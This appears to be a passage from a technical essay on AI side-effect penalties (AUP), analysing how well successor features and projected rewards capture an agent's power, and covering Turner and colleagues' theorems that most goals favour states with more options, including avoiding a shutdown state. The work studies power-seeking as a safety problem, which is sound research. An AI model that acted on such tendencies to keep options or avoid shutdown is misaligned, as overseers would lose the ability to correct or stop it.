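A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every weighting of the features. In the building, the three plans for Rooms A, B and C form such a set if the weights can't be negative. A finite environment always has a finite convex coverage set, because there are only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, and each reward has an optimal policy among them.

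In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) prove that an agent with a complete coverage set can use generalized policy improvement to act optimally for any weighting of the features, with no further training. They also give a procedure for building the set. It starts with the weightings that put all the weight on one feature. It then considers only the weightings at the corners of the surface that plots the best known policy's value for each weighting, because the largest remaining error is always at one of these corners. For each corner, it computes an upper bound on what any policy could earn, given the optimal values already known. It then finds an optimal policy for the weighting with the largest gap between this bound and the best known policy's value.

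With weights that sum to 1, the procedure would run through the building like this:

| Weights on warmth and light | Best known value | Ceiling | New plan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | – | – | Room A |
| 0 and 1 | – | – | Room B |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Room C |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | none |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.92 | none |

Covering two features therefore takes three policies, and the agent has to solve five goals to confirm that nothing is missing.

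The number of features limits how many rewards we need to evaluate one policy, but not how many policies the coverage set may need. If a hundred rooms have warmth and light values that lie along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), each room is the best one for some weighting of the two, so the coverage set needs a hundred policies. Yet an agent could lock the 98 rooms between the endpoints without changing the optimal value of either basis reward.

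Alegre and colleagues tested their procedure on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine looks for treasure on a small grid. The two features are the value of the treasure and a penalty for each step. Ten different policies are optimal for some weighting, one for each treasure. The agent needed 13 rounds to learn a complete set outright, but with generalized policy improvement it could behave optimally for every weighting after learning only three policies. This is encouraging if the agent only has to act well, but it is less help to a designer who needs the optimal values themselves, for the reason given earlier.

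AUP also requires more of the coverage set. In this work, the set has to contain an optimal policy from the agent's starting position, or on average over several starting positions. The AUP penalty compares optimal values after every action the agent considers, in any state it is in. A policy can be optimal from the start and still behave badly in states it never visits, so the set would have to cover every weighting from every state where the agent computes a penalty. Allowing negative weights enlarges the set further. For example, if a goal counts both warmth and light as bad, waiting at the start is better than entering any of the three rooms.

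Adding features makes coverage harder. In the general case, the number of creases grows exponentially with the number of features, and Alegre and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may be impractical with one feature for every state. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect in a gridworld of four connected rooms with 104 states. They divided the states into blocks and gave each block its own feature. With a fixed number of stored policies, the error from missing policies rose as they added features, because the same policies had to cover a larger space of goals. The error from goals outside the span fell, but disappeared only when the features were fine enough to represent every reward.

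### Goals that the features cannot express

All of this still assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of the features. If it is nearly one, the optimal value is nearly right. Suppose a reward R and a feature-linear reward R′ differ by at most ε in every state. Any policy has 1/(1 − γ) of discounted time to spend, and its reward is off by at most ε at each step, so its values under R and R′ differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). When every policy's value moves by no more than that amount, neither does the largest of them. Hence

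|V(s, R) − V(s, R′)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

This holds for optimal values, maximum included, and it needs no assumption about which policies the agent has learned.

The AUP penalty compares two optimal values one step ahead, so its error for this reward can be up to 2γε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 2 for ε = 0.01 and about 20 for ε = 0.1, on a scale where the largest possible penalty is 99. The error can reach this bound. Suppose two sealed rooms have the same features, but the true reward is 0.5 + ε in one and 0.5 − ε in the other. Any feature-linear reward is the same in both rooms, so the penalty computed from it is zero for an action that puts the agent in one room when doing nothing would have put it in the other, while the true penalty is 2γε/(1 − γ).

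A goal can also lie far outside the span even when the features contain all the relevant information. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) gives the example of a reward that peaks at a preferred value of a feature and falls off on both sides. Suppose the rooms have warmth 0, 0.5 and 1, and someone wants the middle one, so the reward is 1 there and 0 in the others. A weighted sum can only favour more warmth or less. Even if we add a constant feature, the closest feature-linear reward is 0.5 in every room, which is off by 0.5 everywhere and favours no room over another.

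Successor features record only the total discounted amount of each feature, so they can evaluate a policy only for rewards that are linear in the features. One remedy is to learn how much discounted time the policy spends at each value of the features. The agent can then evaluate a stored policy for any reward that depends only on the features, including one that is highest at a middle value. When the features take only certain values, this is equivalent to using a separate 0-or-1 feature for each value, which makes the reward linear again but lengthens the list of features. The agent still can't represent a reward that differs between two rooms with identical features, and it still has to find the best policy for each new goal.

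With enough features, every reward becomes linear in them. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Successor Features* that this is trivially possible in a finite environment, with one feature for each combination of state, action and next state. For rewards that depend only on the state, one feature per state is enough, but that again requires the table of numbers that was too long to use in SafeLife.

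One way to measure how much of an arbitrary goal a short list of d features captures is to draw the reward of each of n states independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². A reward function is then a point in n-dimensional space, and the feature-linear rewards form a d-dimensional subspace, provided that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. If all states count equally, the best feature-linear approximation of a reward function is its perpendicular projection onto that subspace.

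Gaussian IID rewards vary equally in all directions. Each of n perpendicular directions therefore carries a variance of σ², and the subspace contains d of them. On average, the approximation captures

dσ²/(nσ²) = d/n

of the total variance. For these rewards it makes no difference which d features the designer picks, though some features are better than others when the goals have more structure.

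In the four-room gridworld with 104 states, four features would capture just under 4% of the variance. SafeLife's largest encoder had 64 features, which would capture about two billionths of the variance if each of the 34 billion arrangements of a 35-cell patch counted as a state with its own independent reward.

In that case the ε/(1 − γ) bound is useless to the designer, because it allows an error as large as the optimal values it is supposed to help approximate. The typical error is almost as large as σ, and with 34 billion states the largest error is between six and seven times σ, so at γ = 0.99 the bound would be more than 600σ. The largest single reward is also between six and seven times σ, so the optimal values could hardly be bigger than the bound.

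The AUP penalty can still work for goals outside the span, because it doesn't have to reproduce anyone's reward function. It needs the optimal values of its auxiliary rewards to change when the optimal values of other goals change. The case for using only a few rewards then depends on whether damage usually affects different goals in the same direction. Turner and colleagues suspect that it does, but the algebra of successor features can't show whether they are right.

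The premise that values add up is true for any fixed policy but false for optimal value, which is what AUP uses. The premise that goals are weighted sums of the features is true if the designer considers only such goals, but almost entirely false if "all goals" means independent rewards for every state.

SafeLife's default setup, with one feature and one auxiliary reward, avoids the problem with adding up values. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the optimal value and the penalty scale by the same number. If the weight is uniform between 0 and 1, the penalty averaged over all weightings is half the penalty from the single reward. The designer can absorb the factor of two into λ, so the single reward can replace the whole distribution over that feature's weights. But those weights only change the strength of one goal, so how well the penalty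 covers other goals depends on how well this goal stands in for the ones the encoder left out.

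## What is lost when all rewards are projected onto a few features

Any d features capture only d/n of the variance of Gaussian IID rewards over n states, which is almost nothing in SafeLife. But an agent gets its power from choosing the best of its options, and it can often choose well while knowing little about its goal. To choose between two rooms, it only needs to know which has the higher reward. So features that capture little of the variance might still capture a useful share of the average optimal value and rank states correctly by power.

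### Replacing a reward with its nearest weighted sum

We project a reward function R onto a set of features by replacing it with the feature-linear reward R̂ that has the smallest mean squared difference from R across states. We find the weights of R̂ by ordinary linear regression of the rewards on the features.

Suppose the reward is 0.2 in Room A and 0.8 in Room B, and the only feature is 1 in both rooms and 0 everywhere else. Any weight on this feature gives the two rooms the same reward, and the best fit is the average of the original rewards, 0.5. If the designer adds a second feature that is 1 in Room A and −1 in Room B, the weights 0.5 and −0.3 recover both rewards exactly.

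Much of the theory of projection comes from zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent first trains without a task, often by learning to act well for many weightings of its features. When someone later supplies a reward function, the agent projects it onto those features and immediately follows the policy it has learned for the resulting weights.

AUP has no access to the rewards that its auxiliary rewards stand in for, but the same mathematics applies. If the designer draws the feature weights from a suitable Gaussian distribution, the auxiliary rewards, which are linear in the features, have exactly the same distribution as white noise projected onto the features. The loss from projection is then also the loss from drawing auxiliary rewards from the features instead of from all reward functions.

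### Why projection lowers the average

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, works out what an agent should do if it learns only the feature weights of its goal. Suppose the rewards are Gaussian and IID with mean 0. A reward function then splits into two perpendicular parts, the projection R̂ and the remainder R − R̂, and for Gaussian rewards these parts are independent. The weights therefore carry no information about the remainder, which averages 0, and so

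E[R | weights] = R̂

A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over all the goals that share a set of weights equals its value under the average of those goals, R̂. The agent's best policy is therefore the optimal policy for R̂. Ollivier proves this for rewards that vary more in states that are rare in the training data. Those rewards are IID only if the data cover all states equally, as the examples here assume.

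Since optimal value is convex in the reward, V(s, R̂) is at most the average optimal value of the goals that share its weights. Averaging over the weights gives

E[V(s, R̂)] ≤ E[V(s, R)]

The left side is what an agent can earn on average if it knows only the weights, and the right side is what it can earn if it knows the whole goal. An agent can always ignore extra information, so knowing more can't make it worse off. For the same reason, adding a feature never lowers the left side.

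Turner proves a related result in the thesis. The value of reward information at a state is its average optimal value minus its optimal value under the mean reward function, and it is never negative. In the five-state building with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the mean reward is 0.5 everywhere, so every state is worth 5 to an agent that knows only the mean. The hub's average optimal value is 6.5, so information about the goal is worth 1.5 there. In the dead end it is worth nothing, since the agent has no choice to make. (One corollary in the thesis calls optimal value concave in the reward, but the inequality behind it implies convexity.)

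Turner's comparison is effectively the case with no features. When Gaussian rewards have mean 0, the optimal value under the mean reward is also 0, so all of the average optimal value is the value of reward information. Features split that value into a part that the weights capture and a part that projection discards. The thesis leaves open when the value of reward information is small. It must be small when all the agent's policies have nearly the same visit distribution, because then no goal can make one policy much better than another.

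The lower bound can fail for other reward distributions. Suppose rewards in the building are uniform between 0 and 1, and the only feature is 1 in the dead end and 0.5 in the other four states. The projected reward in the dead end then averages 0.75 instead of the true 0.5. Subtracting the mean reward before projecting prevents this error. But if the rewards aren't Gaussian, the weights may still carry information about the remainder. Ollivier gives the example of goals that reward a single state. If every state has different features, the weights can identify the goal exactly, so the expected reward given the weights is the original reward rather than its projection.

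### Average optimal value as width

For Gaussian rewards with mean 0, average optimal value also has a geometric meaning. The optimal value, max f · R, is how far the agent's set of visit distributions extends in the direction R. Since R and −R are equally likely, we can average them in pairs:

½ [max f · R + max f · (−R)] = ½ [max f · R − min f · R]

The right side is half the distance between the two ends of the set in that direction, multiplied by the length of R. The average optimal value therefore measures the set's width over random directions, which mathematicians call its Gaussian width. A dead end has only one visit distribution, so its set is a single point with no width. A hub with two rooms gives a line segment, and a hub with three gives a triangle.

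Projecting the reward has the same effect as projecting the visit distribution:

f · R̂ = f̂ · R

The average optimal value over projected rewards is thus the width of the projection of the set of visit distributions onto the space of features. If two policies differ only in how they divide their time between states with identical features, their visit distributions project to the same point, so the difference between them adds nothing to this width. If the features are perpendicular and have length 1, the coordinates of that point are the policy's successor features.

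### One feature for a hundred rooms

How much is lost in the projection depends heavily on the features. Suppose a building has 100 rooms, and an agent can move from any room to any other in one step or stay where it is. With γ close to 1, the step spent moving barely reduces the agent's total value, so the average optimal value per step is the expected largest of 100 independent rewards. For Gaussian rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this is about 2.51.

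Now project those rewards onto a single feature φ, scaled so that its squared values sum to 1. The projected reward in room s is zφ(s), where the weight z is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. When z is positive the agent goes to the room with the largest feature, and when z is negative it goes to the room with the smallest. Its average is therefore

½ E|z| · (max φ − min φ) ≈ 0.40 · (max φ − min φ)

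The scaling fixes the feature's length, so this difference is largest when the feature is concentrated in two rooms. The best single feature is 1/√2 in one room, −1/√2 in another and 0 in the other 98, which gives an average of 0.56. Ollivier derives this two-state optimum for any environment where the agent can reach every state and stay there, when γ is close to 1. In effect, the agent compares the rewards of two states and goes to the better one.

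This feature captures 1% of the variance but 22% of the average optimal value. Most features capture much less of the value. For example, a feature that is 0.1 in half of the rooms and −0.1 in the other half also captures 1% of the variance, but the average optimal value for the projected rewards is only 0.08, about 3% of the average for the full rewards.

With d features, the designer can use the same trick to capture all the differences in reward among d + 1 rooms. The average over projected rewards is then the expected largest of d + 1 draws:

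| Features | Share of variance | Average over projected rewards | Share of full average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.56 | 22% |
| 4 | 4% | 1.16 | 46% |
| 16 | 16% | 1.79 | 72% |
| 64 | 64% | 2.35 | 94% |

The expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws, so this would work surprisingly well even in a very large environment. If an agent could freely reach 34 billion states, 64 features of this kind would capture about a third of the average optimal value, even though they account for a negligible share of the variance.

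These features would still be very bad for detecting side effects. Suppose an action locks every room except the two where the best single feature isn't zero. The agent's power falls from 2.51 to 0.56, but the average over projected rewards stays at 0.56. If the action locks only one of those two rooms and leaves the other 99 open, power falls by only about 0.004, but the average over projected rewards drops by half. A penalty based on this feature would therefore be large for locking that one room, but would not register the loss of the other 98.

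Narrow features are also a practical concern, because training can produce them. Ollivier describes a "rich-get-richer" process in which the agent goes where a feature is high, and training then raises the feature in the places the agent visits. VISR, an earlier method for learning features, optimizes almost the same objective. Gaussian rewards that vary smoothly across the environment don't solve the problem, since they only affect which two states the feature singles out. The two states tend to be far apart, because nearby states have similar rewards and comparing them reveals little.

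Ollivier considers such features undesirable in general and suggests mixing in other kinds of goals, such as reaching one randomly chosen state. If all goals were of that kind, a single feature with a different value in every state would be enough, because the agent could identify the goal from the feature's weight. AUP does not decode goals this way. In SafeLife's default setup, it uses the feature itself as the auxiliary reward, so the agent's best plan for that reward is to seek out the states where the feature is highest.

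There are general bounds on how much a change of reward distribution can matter, but they are far too loose here. Turner proves that a state's POWER under two bounded reward distributions can't differ by more than the Wasserstein distance between them. This is the smallest average amount by which one would have to change the rewards, added up over all states, to turn one distribution into the other. For the hundred rooms and the best single feature, the distance is about 79, but the actual difference in power is 1.94. (Gaussian rewards are unbounded, but cutting them off at some extreme value would satisfy the theorem and barely change the figures.)

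### How projection can reverse a ranking

A large loss would matter little if projection reduced every state's average by the same factor, because the designer could compensate by raising λ. But the factor generally varies from state to state.

Suppose one hall leads to three sealed rooms with identical features, and another leads to two sealed rooms that the features fully distinguish. With Gaussian rewards and γ close to 1, the two halls score as follows:

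| Hall | Power over all rewards | Average over projected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with identical features | 0.85 | 0 |
| Two rooms with different features | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The agent has more power in the first hall than in the second, but measuring power only over feature-linear rewards reverses the order. Each feature-linear reward has the same value in all three rooms of the first hall, so the agent gains nothing by choosing among them, and the reward it collects averages 0. If an action locks two of those rooms, the agent's power over all goals falls from 0.85 to 0, but the AUP penalty is zero for every feature-linear auxiliary reward.

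A result that Turner credits to unpublished work by Jacob Stavrianos limits how much projection can miss. The optimal value of the sum of two reward functions is never more than the sum of their optimal values. Since R is the sum of its projection and the remainder,

E[V(s, R̂)] ≤ E[V(s, R)] ≤ E[V(s, R̂)] + E[V(s, R − R̂)]

The last term is the average optimal value over the remainders. If one state's projected average exceeds another's by more than the second state's average over the remainders, the ranking must be correct. In the example, the second hall leads by 0.56, but the first hall's average over the remainders is 0.85, so this test does not confirm the ranking. A designer could run the test by computer for a small map. In SafeLife, it would require estimating optimal values for rewards outside the features, which the encoder was meant to avoid.

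Randomly chosen features have the advantage of preserving the ranking of states on average. Projecting a Gaussian reward onto d random directions shortens it but leaves its direction uniformly random, and optimal value grows in proportion to the reward's length. So if we average over all choices of the random features, every state's average optimal value shrinks by the same factor, roughly √(d/n). One random feature for the hundred rooms would give about 0.20 instead of 2.51.

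Any particular set of random features can still reverse a ranking. A trained encoder's features aren't random, because training favours whatever helps to reconstruct the image. If an object takes up few pixels, the encoder may not record whether the agent still has it, and every auxiliary reward built from those features will then miss its loss too.

### Features chosen for average performance

A designer might try to avoid these problems by choosing better features. A companion paper, *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025), identifies the features that give the best average performance on goals outside their span. The result assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy, typically the exploratory policy that collected its training data.

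The agent's score is its discounted reward minus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its action probabilities depart from those of the reference policy. The agent projects its goal onto the features, estimates the value of each action under the reference policy, and shifts its probabilities towards the better actions. The best features are those that give the highest average score. Ollivier solves the problem for large T, ignoring terms of order 1/T².

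The paper considers three families of goals. In the first, every state-action pair has a Gaussian reward. In the second, only one randomly chosen pair has a reward. In the third, a random number of pairs have rewards of random size and sign. The same features are optimal for all three families. Among reward functions of a given size, these features are the ones for which the reference policy's possible actions differ most in value.

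In deterministic environments with γ close to 1, the optimal features are the leading eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*, where Δ = I − P, P contains the reference policy's transition probabilities, and the star marks the adjoint. These features vary slowly over long distances. For example, one might rise gradually from one end of a building to the other. When γ is close to 0, the optimal features vary sharply between neighbouring options.

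The two Ollivier papers can therefore lead to very different features for the same white-noise rewards. If the agent can go straight to any state and stay there, the best single feature picks out two states, but the best features are broad if the agent must stay near a reference policy that wanders through a large building.

The restriction also changes what options are worth. Suppose the reference policy chooses at random among k sealed rooms. An agent that can depart only slightly from this policy gains in proportion to the variance of the rooms' rewards, which averages 1 − 1/k. A hundred rooms are then worth only twice as much as two, whereas they are worth 4.4 times as much to an agent free to pick the best room. In this example, a hundred rooms still rank above two under the restriction, but losing 98 of them looks much less serious.

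Ollivier's criterion also averages the score over starting states, giving one number for the whole environment, so it doesn't measure whether the features preserve differences in power between states. Features could score well on this average by improving the agent's choices in common states while leaving out what makes a rare state valuable.

A designer cannot find the best features by minimizing the Bellman gap, a common measure of error in learned values. The gap is the mismatch between a state's estimated value and the reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. Ollivier proves that, for the Gaussian and single-goal families, the average squared gap equals the number of state–action combinations minus d, whichever d features the designer uses. The paper offers no algorithm for learning the optimal features.

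Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, come closer to what AUP needs. They approximate the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the reference policy's average action in that state. The AUP penalty makes a similar comparison, but with doing nothing. Tang and colleagues construct features in order of how strongly the current action affects where the agent goes later, measured by strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … For rewards that depend only on the state, keeping the first k features leaves a mean squared error in the advantages of at most

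(γ/(1 − γ))² · σ²ₖ₊₁

for any reward of size 1. No other approximation built from k features has a smaller worst case, and the same k features also minimize the average error over rewards drawn uniformly from all directions. If a part of the reward has no effect on the delayed advantages, the designer can drop it at no cost.

This guarantee covers all rewards of a given size, including those outside the features. However, it applies to the values of one fixed policy, while AUP uses optimal values. It also weights each error by how often the reference policy takes that action in that state, and irreversible actions may well be rare. If the policy takes an action once in 10,000 steps, the error for that action could be 100 times the root-mean-square error without violating the bound.

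### Tests on tasks outside the features

Zero-shot experiments give some idea of how well policies trained on feature-linear rewards perform on other rewards. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) used three simulated robots, Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, with 10 million recorded steps of task-free exploration for each. They trained an encoder with 50 features, froze it, and trained a policy to maximize weighted sums of those features.

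They then tested each robot on four ordinary tasks, such as standing, running, jumping or doing a flip. The researchers revealed the task's reward in 5,120 random states, fitted the weights by regression, and let the robot act without further training. In one comparison they kept the method the same and changed only how they drew the weights during training. They drew them either uniformly from all directions or from a distribution fitted to the features that the robot had accumulated over stretches of recorded behaviour. The average scores, out of a possible 1,000, were:

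| Robot | Uniform weights | Weights based on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 464 | 579 |
| Walker | 560 | 611 |
| Quadruped | 634 | 704 |

Policies trained only on feature-linear rewards therefore earned a fair amount of reward on tasks that nobody had built into the features. Projection can't explain the whole shortfall from 1,000, because changing the training weights raised the Cheetah's score by 115 points without changing the projection of its task. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that no way of drawing the weights can recover a reward outside the features' span. They don't separate that loss from training error, so it's unclear how much of the remaining shortfall comes from projection.

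In a second experiment, they increased the number of features from 50 to as many as 1,000. With uniform weights, the scores fell sharply beyond 100 features, even though a larger span should leave out less of each goal. At 750 and 1,000 features, the Cheetah and Walker agents failed almost completely. The scores held up much better with weights based on behaviour.

Bendib and colleagues explain the collapse by calculating how much returns differ between policies under a typical weighting. If the weight vector has length 1 and a uniformly random direction, the variance of returns across policies averages 1/d times the total variance of the policies' discounted feature totals, where d is the number of features. A robot's body allows only a limited range of behaviour, so most of the added dimensions contribute little to that total variance. If it stayed the same, going from 50 to 1,000 features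 would make the typical difference in return between policies about 4.5 times smaller. The best policy would stay the same, but training noise could more easily hide the differences. An AUP designer who draws random weights for a long list of features could run into the same problem, because the auxiliary Q-values would barely differ between a harmful action and a harmless one.

High scores on these tests are also weaker evidence about power than they might seem, because two rewards can share an optimal policy even when the same damage lowers their optimal values by very different amounts. The reward for making the Cheetah walk rises with its forward speed up to 2 metres per second and then stays constant. A reward that simply increases with speed would make the robot run as fast as it could, which would also earn the full reward for walking. If an injury cut the robot's top speed from 10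 to 3 metres per second, its optimal value would fall under the reward for speed and stay almost the same under the reward for walking.

There is also evidence that the learned values can be badly wrong. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, examined forward-backward representations, a popular zero-shot method that learns features together with estimates of which states each policy will visit. On two Walker tasks, many of the estimated visits were negative, which is impossible for actual visits, and others were enormous. These errors carried over into the Q-values, and a method designed to correct them only partly succeeded. Making the original networks larger did not measurably improve performance.

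A robot can act well on biased Q-values as long as the best action still has the highest Q-value. The AUP penalty, however, depends on the size of the difference between two actions' Q-values, so any bias that isn't the same for both actions distorts it, even if the features can represent the auxiliary reward exactly.

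## How the choice of reward distribution changes which actions look powerful

The definition of POWER leaves open which goals to average over, so every comparison of power so far has relied on a choice of goals. Turner and colleagues show how much this choice matters with an extreme case. Suppose the reward distribution contains a single reward function, which is 1 in the shutdown state and 0 everywhere else. Shutdown then has the highest possible POWER, because an agent that is switched off receives the full reward at every step.

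The dead end in the five-state building can represent shutdown. Under uniform IID rewards, the dead end has a POWER of 1/2 and the hub has 2/3. Under the distribution that rewards only the dead end, the dead end has a POWER of 1 and the hub has 0, although the building is the same. A designer who wants a few feature rewards to track power therefore has to specify the distribution of goals over which power is measured. Drawing random weights for an encoder's features already chooses one such distribution.

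### Permutations and orbits

Turner and colleagues respond by counting distributions. They permute a reward function by assigning the same rewards to the states in a different order. All the reward functions produced this way make up its orbit. A reward distribution also has an orbit, made up of the distributions produced by applying each permutation to all of its reward functions.

The distribution that rewards only the dead end has five members in its orbit, one for each state that could hold the reward:

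| State holding the reward | POWER of the dead end | POWER of the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1 | 0 |
| Room A | 0 | 1 |
| Room B | 0 | 1 |
| Hub | 0 | 0 |
| Start | 0 | 0 |

Turner and colleagues liken this to a vote. Here the hub wins by two to one, with two ties.

The hub gets at least as many votes as the dead end, whatever distribution we start with. The hub's POWER is the average reward of the better room, while the dead end's POWER is the average of its own reward. Suppose some distribution gives the dead end more POWER. If we swap the rewards of the dead end and Room A, the hub gains access to the reward that made the dead end attractive, and the dead end gets a reward that was already available from the hub, so the hub now has more POWER. Repeating the swap restores the original distribution, so two different distributions never turn into the same one. Each vote for the dead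 end therefore has its own matching vote for the hub.

Turner and colleagues' general theorem covers any two states where the visit distributions available from the first include, after a relabelling of states, all the useful ones available from the second. The first state then has at least as much POWER for "most" reward distributions, meaning that in every orbit, at least as many distributions give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. A single reward function counts as a distribution, so the theorem also applies to individual goals.

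Permuting an IID distribution changes nothing, because every state's reward already follows the same distribution. Its orbit therefore has only one member, and any result that holds for most of the orbit holds for the distribution itself. So the hub has at least as much POWER as the dead end under every IID distribution, not just the uniform one.

"Most" is weaker than it sounds in other ways too. The theorem counts every member of an orbit equally, however unlikely anyone is to specify it, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It also compares only two states at a time, so most distributions may rank A above B, and most may rank B above C, without most ranking all three in that order. A position can also have more POWER than another that is worth more under most goals. Suppose one position is worth 0.6 under every goal, and another is worth 0.5 under two-thirds of goals and 1 under the rest.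 The second has the higher average, at 2/3, but the first is worth more under most goals.

The environment also needs the right symmetry, so that one future can be relabelled exactly into another. Turner and colleagues expect this symmetry in environments with repeated parts, such as a set of similar rooms, but they warn that irregular randomness can break it. SafeLife's living patterns often change chaotically, so an exact relabelling would be hard to find there.

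### Swapping features instead of states

Permuting rewards among states soon produces goals that nobody would write down. A permuted version of Pac-Man's score function might give a high reward to one arrangement of dots and a low reward to an almost identical one, with no rule behind the difference. No short list of features could express such a reward function. A theorem about orbits under such permutations therefore tells us little about feature-linear rewards.

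Turner has since extended the argument by permuting the feature weights instead. In a small gridworld, the agent starts in the middle and can go left or right. On the left it can end up on a plain square or a triangle, and on the right on a plain square, a circle or a star. Each shape has one feature, which equals 1 when the agent stands on that shape and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes its average reward per step, so only the square where it ends up matters.

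If every square can have its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the permutations favour the right, because the two squares on the left fit into the three on the right only once without overlapping. For IID rewards, the actual share is 3/5, because each of the five squares is equally likely to be the best. With feature-linear rewards, both plain squares are worth 0, so only the shapes make a difference. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the shapes in six ways, four of which put the largest weight on the circle or the star. In general, among the weightings that favour one side over the other, at least two thirds favour the right.

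The features also widen the gap in power. When each square has its own uniform reward, the agent can expect a reward of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, a difference of 1/12. With uniform weights on the shapes, it can expect 1/2 and 2/3, a difference of 1/6. So restricting the goals to those that are linear in the features can exaggerate or hide a difference in power.

The argument carries over from states to features under a condition that we can check. Write φ(s) for the list of features in state s, σ for a swap of states and τ for a swap of features. Swapping the states and then reading the features must give the same list as reading the features and then swapping them:

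φ(σ(s)) = τ(φ(s)) for every state s

In the shape world, σ exchanges the triangle with the circle and one plain square with the other, and τ exchanges the triangle and circle features. If we start from the triangle, both routes give a 1 for the circle and 0 for the other shapes. To see why this is enough, apply τ to the weights w of a reward that favours the left:

τ(w) · φ(s) = w · τ(φ(s)) = w · φ(σ(s))

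Swapping two weights gives each state s the reward that σ(s) had before, so it has the same effect as swapping the states. The new reward is still linear in the features, and it favours the right.

Features can also weaken the tendency. Suppose an agent can stay in any of 1,000 living states or die, and its reward depends on only two features, one that is 1 when it is alive and one that is 1 when it is dead. If each state had its own reward instead, at least 1,000 permutations of the rewards would favour survival for every one that favoured death. With the two features, the agent prefers whichever condition has the larger weight, so the ratio is 1:1.

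The power lost by dying also shrinks, but not to zero. A living agent can still choose to die, so with uniform weights it can expect the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. A dead agent can expect 1/2. The loss is 1/6, compared with about 1/2 if each of the 1,001 states has its own uniform reward. A penalty based on these two features would still penalize death, but it would not penalize losing access to 999 of the 1,000 living states.

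In another of Turner's examples, the features are the agent's x and y coordinates. Going left lets it end up at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right lets it end up at (1, 0) or (1, 1). Exchanging x and y can't turn a −1 into a 1, so no feature swap copies either side into the other, and the theorem doesn't apply even though the two sides look like mirror images. For instance, if both weights are −1, the agent does best on the left, and exchanging the two weights doesn't change that.

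The theorem is also uninformative for SafeLife's default setup, which uses a single encoder feature. There is no second feature to swap it with, so every orbit contains only one weighting. If the feature tracks power, this kind of symmetry can't be the reason.

### Positive and signed weights

The sign of the weights also matters a great deal in the coordinate world. If both weights are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent can get an average of 1 on the right and −0.5 on the left. If both are uniform between −1 and 1, it can get an average of 0.25 on either side. The first distribution makes going right look far more powerful, even though the two sides offer the same choices up to a change of sign.

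A single feature is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one state locks the feature at 0.9 for good, while another lets the agent choose between 0.1 and 0.8. For γ close to 1, the optimal values per step are:

| Weight on the feature | Locked at 0.9 | Free to choose 0.1 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| −1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0.35 |

With a positive weight such as +1, optimal value measures the largest amount of the feature that the agent can obtain. Averaging over symmetric weights such as +1 and −1 instead measures the range of amounts the agent can choose from, as with Gaussian rewards. A state without options therefore scores 0, whatever amount of the feature it is locked into.

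Turner and colleagues used only positive weights in SafeLife, so with one feature the auxiliary reward measured how much of that feature the agent could obtain. Positive weights would suit a feature that people want more of, such as the number of intact patterns, but the sign of an autoencoder's feature is arbitrary. Flipping the sign and adjusting the decoder to match would leave the reconstructed images unchanged. Whether the agent preserves access to high or low values of the feature may therefore be an accident of training.

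A designer could fix this by using the feature and its negative as two auxiliary rewards. Suppose doing nothing leaves the agent free to choose 0.1 or 0.8, and an action locks the feature at 0.9. The positive reward alone gives a penalty of 0.1 per step. The best attainable negative reward changes by 0.8, so the mean penalty rises to 0.45. The designer would have to train one more Q-network, which adds another source of error to the penalty.

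The sign of the weights also matters for the conjecture that optimal values rise and fall together across goals. An action that only closes off options can't raise the optimal value of a feature or of its negative, but an action that shifts the agent's whole range of feature values upwards raises the optimal value of the feature and lowers that of its negative. So the conjecture is more plausible for damage that leaves the agent with fewer options than for changes that leave it with different ones. If all the weights are positive, a designer would not see the disagreement between a feature and its negative that such changes can cause.

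Turner gives a similar analysis of the strategy game StarCraft II. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end, and the opponent's policy is fixed. If any weight is positive, training favours gathering that resource. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and has no reason to care whether it loses. But negative weights don't always remove the motive to gain power, because an agent that starts with a huge stockpile might have to build up its industry before it can spend everything.

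### Agents that someone could retarget

A theorem about "most" goals can't settle which goals matter, so some researchers have asked which goals an agent could come to have. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a reward function used in training. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if permuting its parameters can switch its choice from the first set to the second.

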